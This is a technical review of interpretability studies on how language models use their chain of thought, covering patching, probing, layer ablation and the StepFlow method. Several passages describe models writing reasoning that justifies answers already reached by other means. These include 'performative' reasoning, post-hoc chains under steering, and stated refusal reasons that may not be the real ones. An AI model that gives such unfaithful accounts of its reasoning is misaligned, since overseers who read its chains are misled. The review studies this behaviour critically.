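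The effect also depended on the layer. In the lower layers, swapping the state at the answer in the chain of thought had an effect. In the middle layers, this effect faded and swapping the state at the last token before the answer in the response began to have one, presumably because attention had by then copied the answer from one place to the other. The reasoning-focus heads are in roughly the same layers, although the team didn't test the heads themselves.

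The experiment is good evidence that the response can take its answer from the end of the chain. It doesn't show that the earlier steps matter, because the patched token already states the conclusion. A model could settle on "5" before it begins to reason, write a chain to match, and still copy "5" from the chain into its response. The paper also describes the direction of the swap in two opposite ways, so it's unclear whether the experiment tests if the state is sufficient or necessary.

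### Patching from every token of a chain

Ordinary patching needs two runs whose positions match. This is a problem for anyone who wants to compare a run that includes a chain with one that goes straight to the answer, since the second run has no positions that correspond to the chain. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, get around it by patching from every token of the chain into a single position. Their algorithm works as follows:

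1. Give the model a word problem after a worked example with reasoning, so that it writes a chain. Save the output of every head at every token of that chain.
2. Give it the same problem after an example with only an answer, and stop at the words "The answer is".
3. Take the saved output of one head at one token of the chain, and put it in place of that head's output where the second run is about to answer. Record how the next-token probabilities change. Do this separately for every head and every token.
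4. Label each token of the chain with its word class, such as noun, verb or number, and average each head's effects within each class.
5. Select the three best heads for each class. If a head qualifies in several classes, keep it only in the one where it did best.
6. Patch all the selected heads into the second run together.

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers with 14 heads each, or 336 heads in total. For a chain of 30 tokens, the third step therefore takes 30 × 336 = 10,080 runs. The fourth step uses averaging because the effects of single tokens are noisy. The last step is necessary because no single head changed the output much.

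Dura and colleagues used two measures of success. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's next-token probabilities $P$ and those of the run with a chain, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \ln\frac{2P_t}{P_t+Q_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \ln\frac{2Q_t}{P_t+Q_t}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they share no possible tokens. The other measure is the usual recovery score, applied to the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other token. The table gives averages over 32 problems.

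| Source of the patched outputs | Divergence from the run with a chain | Margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0% |
| Chain for the same problem | 0.242 | 18% |
| Chain for a different problem | 0.259 | 10% |

The third row is the most informative because a chain for a different problem produced nearly 90% of the reduction in divergence, even though such a chain generally contains the wrong numbers. Dura and colleagues suggest that the heads carry reasoning patterns that the model can reuse across problems. The heads could also carry something simpler, such as a signal that the next token should be the kind of number that ends a chain. The margin recovered, which depends on getting this particular answer right, fell by almost half.

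The team chose the heads for each problem by their effect on that same problem, so selection alone would produce some improvement. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors in place of the saved outputs, and report that this did not reproduce the improvement. The control helps, but it had fewer chances to find something that worked, because it tried only one random vector for each head while the real search could choose among several word classes.

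With real patches, about 70% to 76% of the selected heads were in the middle layers. When the patches came from the same problem, about a quarter were in the late layers. But random vectors also gave a majority in the middle layers, at 60% to 64%, and layer 14 was the most common choice in every condition, including the random ones. Middle layers may therefore be sensitive to any disturbance at the point where the model answers. The real patches differed from the random vectors in the share of selected heads in early layers, which was 2% to 5% compared with 22% to 25%.

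Even this result applies only to the position where the model answers, because the method patches only that position. It can't detect what the early layers do at other positions while the model writes its chain of thought.

The team's other experiment covers the period when the model is writing the chain. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, and in the chain condition they did this at every token the model wrote. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 32. Where patching was involved, the team selected the heads by divergence.

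| Heads removed | With a chain | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected with real patches | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected with random vectors | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The selected heads clearly matter, since the model solved no problems with a chain of thought once they were removed. But removing the heads that responded most to random vectors was nearly as harmful, and slightly more harmful when the model answered directly. The model's errors also make the result harder to interpret, because it sometimes dropped the phrase "The answer is", mixed in material from the worked example, or garbled numbers. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning in several overlapping ways, not as a circuit for reasoning alone. Because the study used one small model and 32 problems, I would put little weight on the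 exact percentages.

### How well does the three-part account hold?

The models differ in size, so the comparison is easier with depth as a share of the whole stack.

| Model | Finding | Layers | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Relations between words easiest to detect | 10–15 of 32 | 31–47% |
| Llama-2 7B | Heads write the next word of the chain | from 16 of 32 | from 50% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Heads read the chain during the response | 8–16 of 32 | 25–50% |
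| R1-Qwen-7B | Heads read the chain during the response | 14–22 of 28 | 50–79% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Heads read the chain during the response | 12–20 of 28 | 43–71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Layer with the most selected heads | 14 of 24 | 58% |

In all of these models, attention heads in roughly the middle layers bring information relevant to the answer to the position where the model is about to write. Mamidanna and colleagues' work on silent arithmetic fits this pattern, since Llama 3 8B could bring the numbers it needed to the last token in two layers near the middle. But these heads lie mostly in the lower half of the distilled Llama model and mostly in the upper half of the larger Qwen model, although both learned from R1's output, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another.

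A layer can move information without reasoning with it. These studies mainly examine attention heads, but some of the calculation may take place in the MLPs. In Llama-2, heads chosen for their role in inference were also enough for copying, so the evidence for a separate reasoning stage is weak even within the attention layers.

Early layers seem to do more than parse the text. In Llama-2, the relations between invented words became easier to detect from the first layer onwards, and Hochman and colleagues' work on factual recall also suggests a larger role for early layers. Writing a chain gives these layers more to do, since by the routing rule they can use any result the model has written, such as that Max is a tumpus.

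The evidence that late layers produce the output depends most on the method, because answers tend to show up late with the logit lens. Patching in the distilled models gives better support, because the answer's influence moved to the final token position in deeper layers.

### Removing whole layers

Another way to look for specialised layers is to remove one and see which abilities suffer. Since a layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can skip layer $l$ by setting

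$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1}$$

at every position, which passes the stream on unchanged. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training and Invariant after Post-Training*, did this with base models and with versions that had received further training. Removing certain critical layers reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 80%, while factual recall fell much less. The same layers remained critical after instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, so later training seems to build on a structure that the base model already has.

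It is tempting to conclude that these layers are where the model does mathematics. But a written solution has many steps, and a small amount of general damage can ruin it. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 90%, whatever the subject. A factual question that takes one step falls from 99% to 90%. A mathematics problem that takes ten steps falls from

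$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.90^{10} \approx 35\%$$

The layer in this example has no special connection with mathematics, yet its removal costs 55 percentage points there and only 9 on recall.

Factual recall may also survive because of the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found. Removing layers also gives the layers above them hidden states unlike those they normally receive. For example, if layer 12 normally puts numbers into a form that layer 13 can use, removing layer 12 will stop the model from adding even if the addition takes place in layer 13.

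A fairer comparison would use tasks of the same length, such as a ten-step calculation and a ten-step chain of factual deductions. The evidence would be stronger still if removing one layer harmed the calculation much more than the deductions, and removing another did the reverse. General damage or a difference in difficulty could not easily explain both results. Even then, the layers might only supply something that the calculation or the deductions need.

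## Is the answer settled before the chain of thought is written?

Researchers have found evidence that a model works out its answer while it reads the question and then writes a chain of thought that leads up to it. They have also found evidence that it has no answer until the chain supplies one. The findings differ partly because researchers have tested three different claims. The first is that an observer with access to the hidden states could predict the answer before the chain begins. The second is that the answer is already fixed by then, so nothing the model writes will change it. The third is that the written chain causes the answer.

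One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that in a set of true-or-false questions, statements containing the word "always" are usually false. A probe could detect the word and predict many of the model's answers, even if the model still has to work through each statement. A model that settles on "false" immediately may still copy its response from the chain of thought, as in the earlier pentagon example.

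| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is predictable | Train a probe on hidden states from before the chain | The probe predicts the final answer on new questions |
| The answer is fixed | Remove the chain, or insert one that argues for a different answer | The answer stays the same |
| The chain causes the answer | Change the chain's text or hidden states and leave the question alone | The answer changes accordingly |

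### Predictable but not fixed

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and built a probe by subtracting the average state for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. They evaluated the probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, which is 0.5 for guessing.

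The AUC for predicting answers in advance was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Chains of thought helped most on logical deduction, so it makes sense that those answers were harder to predict.

Within that task, though, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain of thought, which raised its accuracy from 65% to 90%, and its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. Such a probe predicts the model's answer, whether right or wrong, so if a weak model's answers vary between attempts, they will be hard to predict even when its chain does nothing useful.

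To test whether the answers were fixed, the team took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the chain with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning they had written. The team then inserted chains with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed more than half of every model's answers, even though the probe had predicted them almost perfectly and the models could reach them without a chain.

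Removing a chain can also change answers that didn't depend on it. Removing Gemma 2 9B's chain on the sports questions changed 52% of its answers. The model scored 78% when told to answer directly and 89% with a chain, so at most about a quarter of its correct answers should have depended on the chain. The ellipsis probably confused the model in some other way.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden states. This flipped answers more often than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. They see this as evidence that the model committed to an answer before the chain. But they steered at every token after the prompt, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer while the model is writing, not that the state at the colon had already fixed it. In a reasoning model, neither kind of steering changed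 many answers.

### Arithmetic that happens in the chain

Many of these questions need little more than recall. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that require calculation, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, a model copies out the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it into the other equation and writes A = 6. The problems have five levels of difficulty, which differ in how many calculations are needed, whether an equation uses a variable before its value is known, and whether there is an irrelevant equation. Every value is a single digit, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

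The team trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sums in common. The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and during the chain of thought.

| Value to predict | Calculations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
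| A in the same problem | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2" | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| An irrelevant variable | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Kudo and colleagues counted a value as present once a probe's accuracy exceeded 90%, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten digits. By this standard, no value that needed a calculation was present before the chain of thought. During the chain, the needed values passed the threshold in the order they were calculated, each a few tokens before the model wrote it. The irrelevant value never passed the threshold. On the two-step problems, the team found the same order in all nine models they tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters.

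The 50.5% in the first row suggests the model makes some progress on "2 + 3" while reading the question. To test whether the model uses this progress, the team patched in hidden states from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the text fixed up to the token they were testing and checked whether that token changed to match the other problem.

Patching the chain of thought often changed the final answer, but patching the question had little effect. Patching affected the intermediate value in a similar way. When the model was about to write the 5 in "B = 5", patching the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed the number. Patching the same equation in the question did almost nothing, even though a probe there was correct about half the time. In some models outside the Qwen family, patching the question had a weak effect.

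In this experiment, the team fixed the words of the chain, so the question could influence the answer only directly. A question normally also influences the answer by shaping the chain, but the team states that this route is outside the scope of their study. The chain also repeats every equation, so the model can read the copy when someone patches the original. The team uses "faithful" to mean that the answer depends on the chain.

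### How far ahead does a model plan?

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, compared 12 tasks, from general knowledge to competition mathematics, and let the models write their chains freely. Their probe, Tele-Lens, compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and expands the result again before the model's own unembedding:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,B_l\,\mathrm{GELU}(A_l h^l)\big)$$

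Training adjusts $A_l$ and $B_l$ for each layer. The nonlinear step lets this probe detect patterns that a linear probe would miss, so its failure to find the answer is stronger evidence that the answer is absent.

The team studied Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. They probed the first five tokens of each chain of thought, and the probes worked best on layers between the middle and the top. For their main analysis they used layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3 and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5, both three quarters of the way up.

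The probe did well within the first few tokens on commonsense and general knowledge questions, but performed close to chance on three tasks that require an explicit procedure. In one of these tasks, Parity, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer as the model counted the last digits.

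| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | All digits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The whole sequence was in the question, so a model that had worked out the answer in advance could have shown it from the start. The earlier counting may still have made progress while the figures stayed flat, because the last digit can turn an even count into an odd one, leaving the final answer undetermined until nearly all the work is done.

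Xu and colleagues also used the probe to predict upcoming tokens and the length of the chain. In the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for about the next two tokens. The probe did not predict length reliably on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but the length of a parity question largely determines the length of its chain.

On almost every task, the early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to skip the chain. The team concludes that the early signal is a vague impression, not a finished plan. The comparison also shows that being able to answer immediately is different from already having an answer in the hidden states. When a model has to answer, it runs further passes directed at producing an answer, which it doesn't yet need to do at the start of an ordinary chain.

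### Reasoning after the answer is available

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to track the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their chains of thought. They trained probes to predict the final answer, interrupted the chain at many points and forced the model to answer, and had another language model, a monitor, judge whether the text so far had reached an answer.

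On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers matched the eventual answer at a high rate from the beginning, while the monitor took much longer to reach a similar rate. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The team measured the mismatch as the difference between how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable mismatch remained even on the harder questions.

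Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning. Their evidence shows that the answer was available before the text revealed it, but not that the rest of the reasoning was for show. A model that checked a likely answer before stating it would produce the same gap. Still, most of the checking made little difference to the result. When the team stopped the chain as soon as the probe predicted the answer with high confidence, the model used up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

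Forecasting questions fall in between. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of questions, a forecasting model forced to answer without a chain of thought gave the same answer it most often gave with one. The chain mainly raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

### Do words such as "Wait" carry the answer?

The studies above look for a particular answer in the hidden states. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, instead estimated how strongly the hidden state at each token of a chain is related to the correct answer. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to measure for vectors with thousands of numbers, so the team used a substitute called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

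$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X\,C\,K_Y\,C)$$

The table $K_X$ lists the similarity between every pair of samples' hidden states from the chain. $K_Y$ does the same for the states the model forms when it reads the correct answer, $n$ is the number of samples, and $C$ subtracts the averages. The score is high when pairs that are similar in one table are also similar in the other. With the similarity measure the paper describes, the score cannot exceed 1, yet the reported averages go up to 4.0, so the figures, which are not amounts of information in bits, must include some rescaling.

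The team tested six reasoning models on 100 competition mathematics problems, using states from the last layer. In most of the chain the score stayed fairly level, but it rose sharply at a few tokens. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the scores fall below, a token counts as a peak when its score $m_t$ satisfies

$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of the tokens, depending on the model. When the team applied the unembedding to the states at these peaks, the most common words included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

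Qian and colleagues say they don't know what causes the peaks. They may occur because these words start a new step. At that point the model has just produced a result and its next words determine how that result is used, so its state may summarise more of the problem than it does halfway through a formula. Or some of the words may appear at peaks simply because they are common. "So" and "Let" appear throughout mathematical writing, and for QwQ-32B, one of the models, the frequent words at peaks included "the" and "we".

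The paper also proves that a model's chance of error, $p_e$, is limited by the information in its hidden states:

$$p_e \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j} I(y;\, h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

Here $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the answer $y$, and each term in the sum is the information that state $h_j$ adds to the earlier ones. The peaks don't measure this added information, because the team scored each state on its own. A state that only repeats earlier ones could produce a peak and add nothing to the sum.

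A more direct test is to prevent the model from writing these words. When Qian and colleagues set the probabilities of the peak words to zero, accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell substantially. Blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. But two other studies found almost no loss from similar interventions. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that suppressing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" shortened chains without reducing overall performance. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a penalty on "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words shortened responses to MATH-500 problems by about 1,000 tokens each and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

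The choice of words may explain the disagreement. The peak words that Qian and colleagues identified also include "So", "Let", "If", "Then" and "Therefore", which are harder to avoid in a mathematical argument than most randomly chosen tokens. Models can also still express doubt under a ban, for instance by writing "But wait" when they can't begin with "Wait". So there is only weak evidence that a model needs the expressions of doubt themselves.

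### What a transformer can't do without its chain

All these results depend on the models and questions the researchers chose. *Ceiling of a Task*, by He and colleagues, gives a limit that applies to every transformer, however it was trained. It assumes a fixed number of layers, a text no longer than a polynomial in the input length $n$, and internal numbers whose precision grows no faster than $\log n$. Under these assumptions, one forward pass is equivalent to a "shallow" circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input.

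Now suppose that a model writes a chain and someone replaces it with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, such as a row of dots. The model then has only a fixed number of passes in which to use the question, and together these still form a shallow circuit. If the ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach, then

$$\text{accuracy with the chain erased} \;\le\; \text{ceiling of the task}$$

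A puzzle starts with five different cups in a row and a list of $n$ moves. Each move rearranges the cups in one of the 60 ways that take an even number of swaps, and the question asks for the final arrangement. The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. A model that writes down the arrangement after every move can solve the puzzle one easy step at a time. By the theorem, without those notes no transformer can do noticeably better on a long enough list than guessing, which is right one time in 60. A shallow circuit can track a dial with 60 positions, however, because the turns can be added up in any order.

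The low limit for the cups assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that shallow circuits of this kind cannot compute everything in the larger class NC¹. The limit also applies only to lists of moves above a certain length, which depends on the model. In the paper's experiments, models without a chain of thought could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

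In experiments by He and colleagues, small four-layer models trained to write out every arrangement solved lists of up to 128 moves perfectly. When the team replaced the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% (guessing would give 1.7%). Models that skipped some of the arrangements never did better than guessing, even with their chains intact.

The tests on larger models support the theorem less clearly. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-move puzzles with its full chain, and no Qwen3 model solved more than 3% without one. But the models did equally badly without a chain on the dial version, where the ceiling is 100%. Something other than the ceiling must have limited them there, and it may have limited them on the short cup puzzles too.

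### Erasing the chain on mathematics problems

He and colleagues also erased the chains of four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. They edited the finished chain and made the model answer immediately.

| Problems | Models | Accuracy lost when the chain was erased |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | All four | 0.52 to 0.60 |
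| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 0.69 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 0.82 |

A loss of 0.82 means that accuracy fell by 82 percentage points. On most of these problems, the models didn't have an answer ready before they began to write. No one knows the ceiling for either set, so the figures measure how much these models rely on their chains but don't test the theorem. They may also overstate that reliance, because a reasoning model rarely has to answer after a meaningless chain. But four ways of erasing the chain gave results within 11 points of each other, so the loss doesn't depend on one particular kind of filler.

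Cutting the chain of thought short shows when the model becomes able to answer correctly. Given the first quarter of its chain on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B answered 13% of the problems correctly, and that text already contained the correct answer for 16%. Given three quarters, it answered 60% correctly, and the text contained the correct answer for 68%. The model's accuracy therefore rose roughly in line with how often its chain had already mentioned the answer.

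Reordering the sentences barely changed accuracy, by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. By the end of the chain, the model seems to need only the sentence with the result, so it probably doesn't repeat the argument before it responds.

### When is the chain an explanation?

Whether a model uses the chain to work out its answer depends on how hard the question is for that model. Boppana and colleagues gave the same recall questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain, whereas in the full-sized R1 it was accurate almost immediately. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory. On MATH-500, larger models solved more problems both with and without a chain,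 so erasing the chain lowered their accuracy by about as much as it did for smaller models.

Training can change how much a model writes. The small model that Xu and colleagues trained on their tasks performed about as well overall as Qwen3 but wrote chains of roughly 1,000 characters, compared with Qwen3's more than 10,000, so much of a long chain may be unnecessary. But training didn't remove the need for a chain. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the small models of He and colleagues solved 71% to 80% of puzzles like the one with the cups, but still did no better than guessing without their chains.

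Even when a model needs its chain, the chain may poorly explain how the model reached its answer. The theorem requires the chain to contain the work in some form, but a person might not be able to follow it. The hidden states at the chain's positions can also contain more than the words do. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), moving single states from a chain into a run that answered directly sometimes produced the correct answer, even though the written chain had ended with a wrong one.

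When a model doesn't need its chain of thought to reach an answer, the text may only justify an answer that has another cause. In one of the steering experiments by Cox and colleagues, the model correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi. After they steered it towards the opposite answer, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and argued from there. In other cases it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A reader who saw only the text would have no sign that steering had caused the answer, though ordinary chains of thought don't necessarily contain these errors.

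Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. When a chain contains them, the model was probably uncertain about the question. But the results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point in the chain, so "Wait, that's wrong" is weak evidence that the model changed its answer there.

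How much computation a decision needs is therefore a reasonable guide to how much its chain of thought can explain. A correct answer to a hard AIME problem almost certainly depends on steps in the chain, which a reader can check. Refusing a request may take far less computation, so the large losses on AIME are no reason to assume that a model's stated reasons for refusing are the real ones.

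## How does the flow differ when the reasoning goes wrong?

When a model needs its chain of thought, the result of each step has to reach the later steps that depend on it. A model can derive a result correctly and then fail to use it. On one AIME 2024 problem, a model derived the terms −468 sin θ and +36 sin θ but dropped the second when adding them, and its final answer was wrong. The example comes from *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* by Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who looked for the cause of such errors in how information passes between steps.

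### From token scores to a map of steps

Their tool, Step-Saliency, starts from saliency, which multiplies an attention weight by its gradient. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for the token that the model writes from position $i$, the score for an earlier position $j$ at layer $l$ is

$$s_{ij}^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\left|a_{ij}^{l,k}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial a_{ij}^{l,k}}\right|$$

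where $H$ is the number of heads. Taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out, but it also hides whether position $j$ made the token more likely or less likely. The method then divides each score by the total for position $i$, which turns the scores into shares $\tilde{s}_{ij}^{\,l}$ that add up to 1. Finally, it averages the shares over every pair of tokens in an earlier step $A$ and a later step $B$:

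$$M_{B \leftarrow A}^{l} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\sum_{j \in A}\tilde{s}_{ij}^{\,l}$$

Suppose each step has two tokens. If the first token of $B$ gives shares of 0.2 and 0.1 to the tokens of $A$, and the second gives 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. Each average becomes one square in a grid of steps, and darker squares mean stronger influence. The question and the final response each have their own place in the grid.

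The loss is computed on the token the model actually wrote, so a map of a wrong solution shows what the wrong tokens depended on. The map includes only direct links. If step 5 uses a result from step 3, which got it from step 1, the map may show no link between steps 1 and 5 even though the information reached step 5.

### Shallow lock-in and deep decay

Xu and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problems. In the lowest layers, the steps of correct solutions were visibly linked to the question and to several earlier steps. In wrong solutions, most of the saliency stayed within the current step and its immediate neighbours, a pattern the researchers call shallow lock-in.

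In the upper layers, the link to the chain of thought weakened in all solutions, but faster in wrong ones. The final response then depended mostly on its own words and the last few steps. The paper calls this deep decay. Both patterns appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Chain length can affect these maps. Suppose 40% of a response's saliency falls on a chain of 4,000 tokens, an average of 0.0001 per token. The same share spread over 8,000 tokens averages 0.00005, so the link looks half as strong even though the response depends on the chain just as much. If wrong solutions are longer, some of the apparent decay could come from the averaging.

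The text of wrong chains also differs. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations, reports that wrong chains contain more unresolved contradictions from the first steps and more uncertainty and backtracking around the middle. A saliency map of a wrong chain might therefore reflect these differences in the text rather than what caused them.

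Losing information from an earlier step isn't always harmful either, since a model should ignore a step that is wrong. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a chain depend on one another, 79.6% of the errors in reasoning models' chains never connect to the final answer, and only 14.4% lead to a wrong one. Even when the chain is sound, the model may need very little of it by the end, since He and colleagues found that the sentence with the result was usually enough.

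In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used attention weights and found a pattern similar to deep decay. They measured which part of the chain each response token attended to, on average, in the middle and later layers. In correct solutions, this point moved steadily forward through the chain, and attention kept returning to key steps. Attention was more scattered in wrong solutions. Three annotators looked for the orderly pattern in 200 solutions to school mathematics problems and agreed on 197. Among those 197, they found it in 159 of the 171 correct solutions but only 3 of the 26 wrong ones.

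This correlation is strong, but as with the reasoning-focus heads, it may only reflect responses that retell the chain in order. Chen and colleagues also steered models towards orderly reading, which raised accuracy on these problems by up to 2.6 points. In the model with that gain, ordinary steering from wrong towards correct solutions added 1.7 points, so selecting examples by their reading pattern added only another 0.9.

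The evidence about neglecting the question is less consistent. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) reports that at 22 of the first 32 positions in the answer, models attended significantly more to the original question when their solutions were wrong. When their solutions were correct, they relied more on their own restatement of it. The study measured attention only at the start of the answer, so it doesn't directly contradict shallow lock-in, but it suggests that more attention to the question isn't always better.

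### StepFlow's attention correction

Xu and colleagues used the two patterns to design StepFlow, which changes a model's computation as the model generates text and requires no retraining. One component, the Odds-Equal Bridge, corrects attention in the lowest quarter of the layers. It divides the positions a head can attend to into earlier context, current text and everything else. If the earlier context receives less than a minimum share of attention, the method raises that share to the minimum and takes the difference from the current text.

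Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to earlier context, 0.7 to the current step and 0.2 elsewhere, and the minimum is 0.3. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the head's raw scores, or logits, so adding log 3 to a logit triples its weight. The two shifts are

$$\lambda_{\text{earlier}} = \log\frac{0.3}{0.1} = \log 3 \approx 1.10, \qquad \lambda_{\text{current}} = \log\frac{0.5}{0.7} = \log\frac{5}{7} \approx -0.34$$

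The correction raises the weight on the earlier context to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and lowers the weight on the current step to 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5. The other 0.2 stays the same, and the total is still 1. Tokens within a group keep their relative weights, so the correction can't favor the one earlier token that matters over the rest of the earlier context.

In practice the minimum is lower. With $|B|$ tokens of earlier context and $|S|$ tokens of current text, it is

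$$\tau = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{|B|}{|B|+|S|}},\; 0.15\right)$$

For a question of 200 tokens, the minimum stays at 0.15 until the chain is about 8,700 tokens long.

The groups are also coarser than the diagnosis suggests. While the model writes its chain, "earlier context" means only the question, and the whole chain so far counts as current text. The method therefore does nothing if a head attends to the latest step and the question but ignores every step in between. The chain becomes earlier context only when the model writes its response.

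### The residual between steps

The other component, Step Momentum Injection, works in the top quarter of the layers. At the end of a step $A$, it averages the value vectors $v_j$, which the attention heads compute at each position as the material to copy. It then adds a small multiple of this average to the hidden state at the first token of the next step:

$$m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A} v_j, \qquad h' = h + 0.06\,m$$

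This gives the next step a faint summary of the one just finished. It can help earlier steps only if their content survives from one step to the next. According to the paper's appendix, the additions occur only at boundaries within the chain, so they help the response, where deep decay appears, only indirectly.

A normal attention layer multiplies value vectors by another matrix before adding them to the residual stream, but the formula omits this matrix. Unless the implementation includes it, the added vector may not represent the previous step in a form that later layers can use.

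### How much does StepFlow help?

Xu and colleagues tested five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on four sets of mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond's science questions, and LiveCodeBench's programming tasks. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the unmodified model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
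| R1-Distill 7B | 8.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 2.4 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 1.9 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.6 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.3 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 8.9 |

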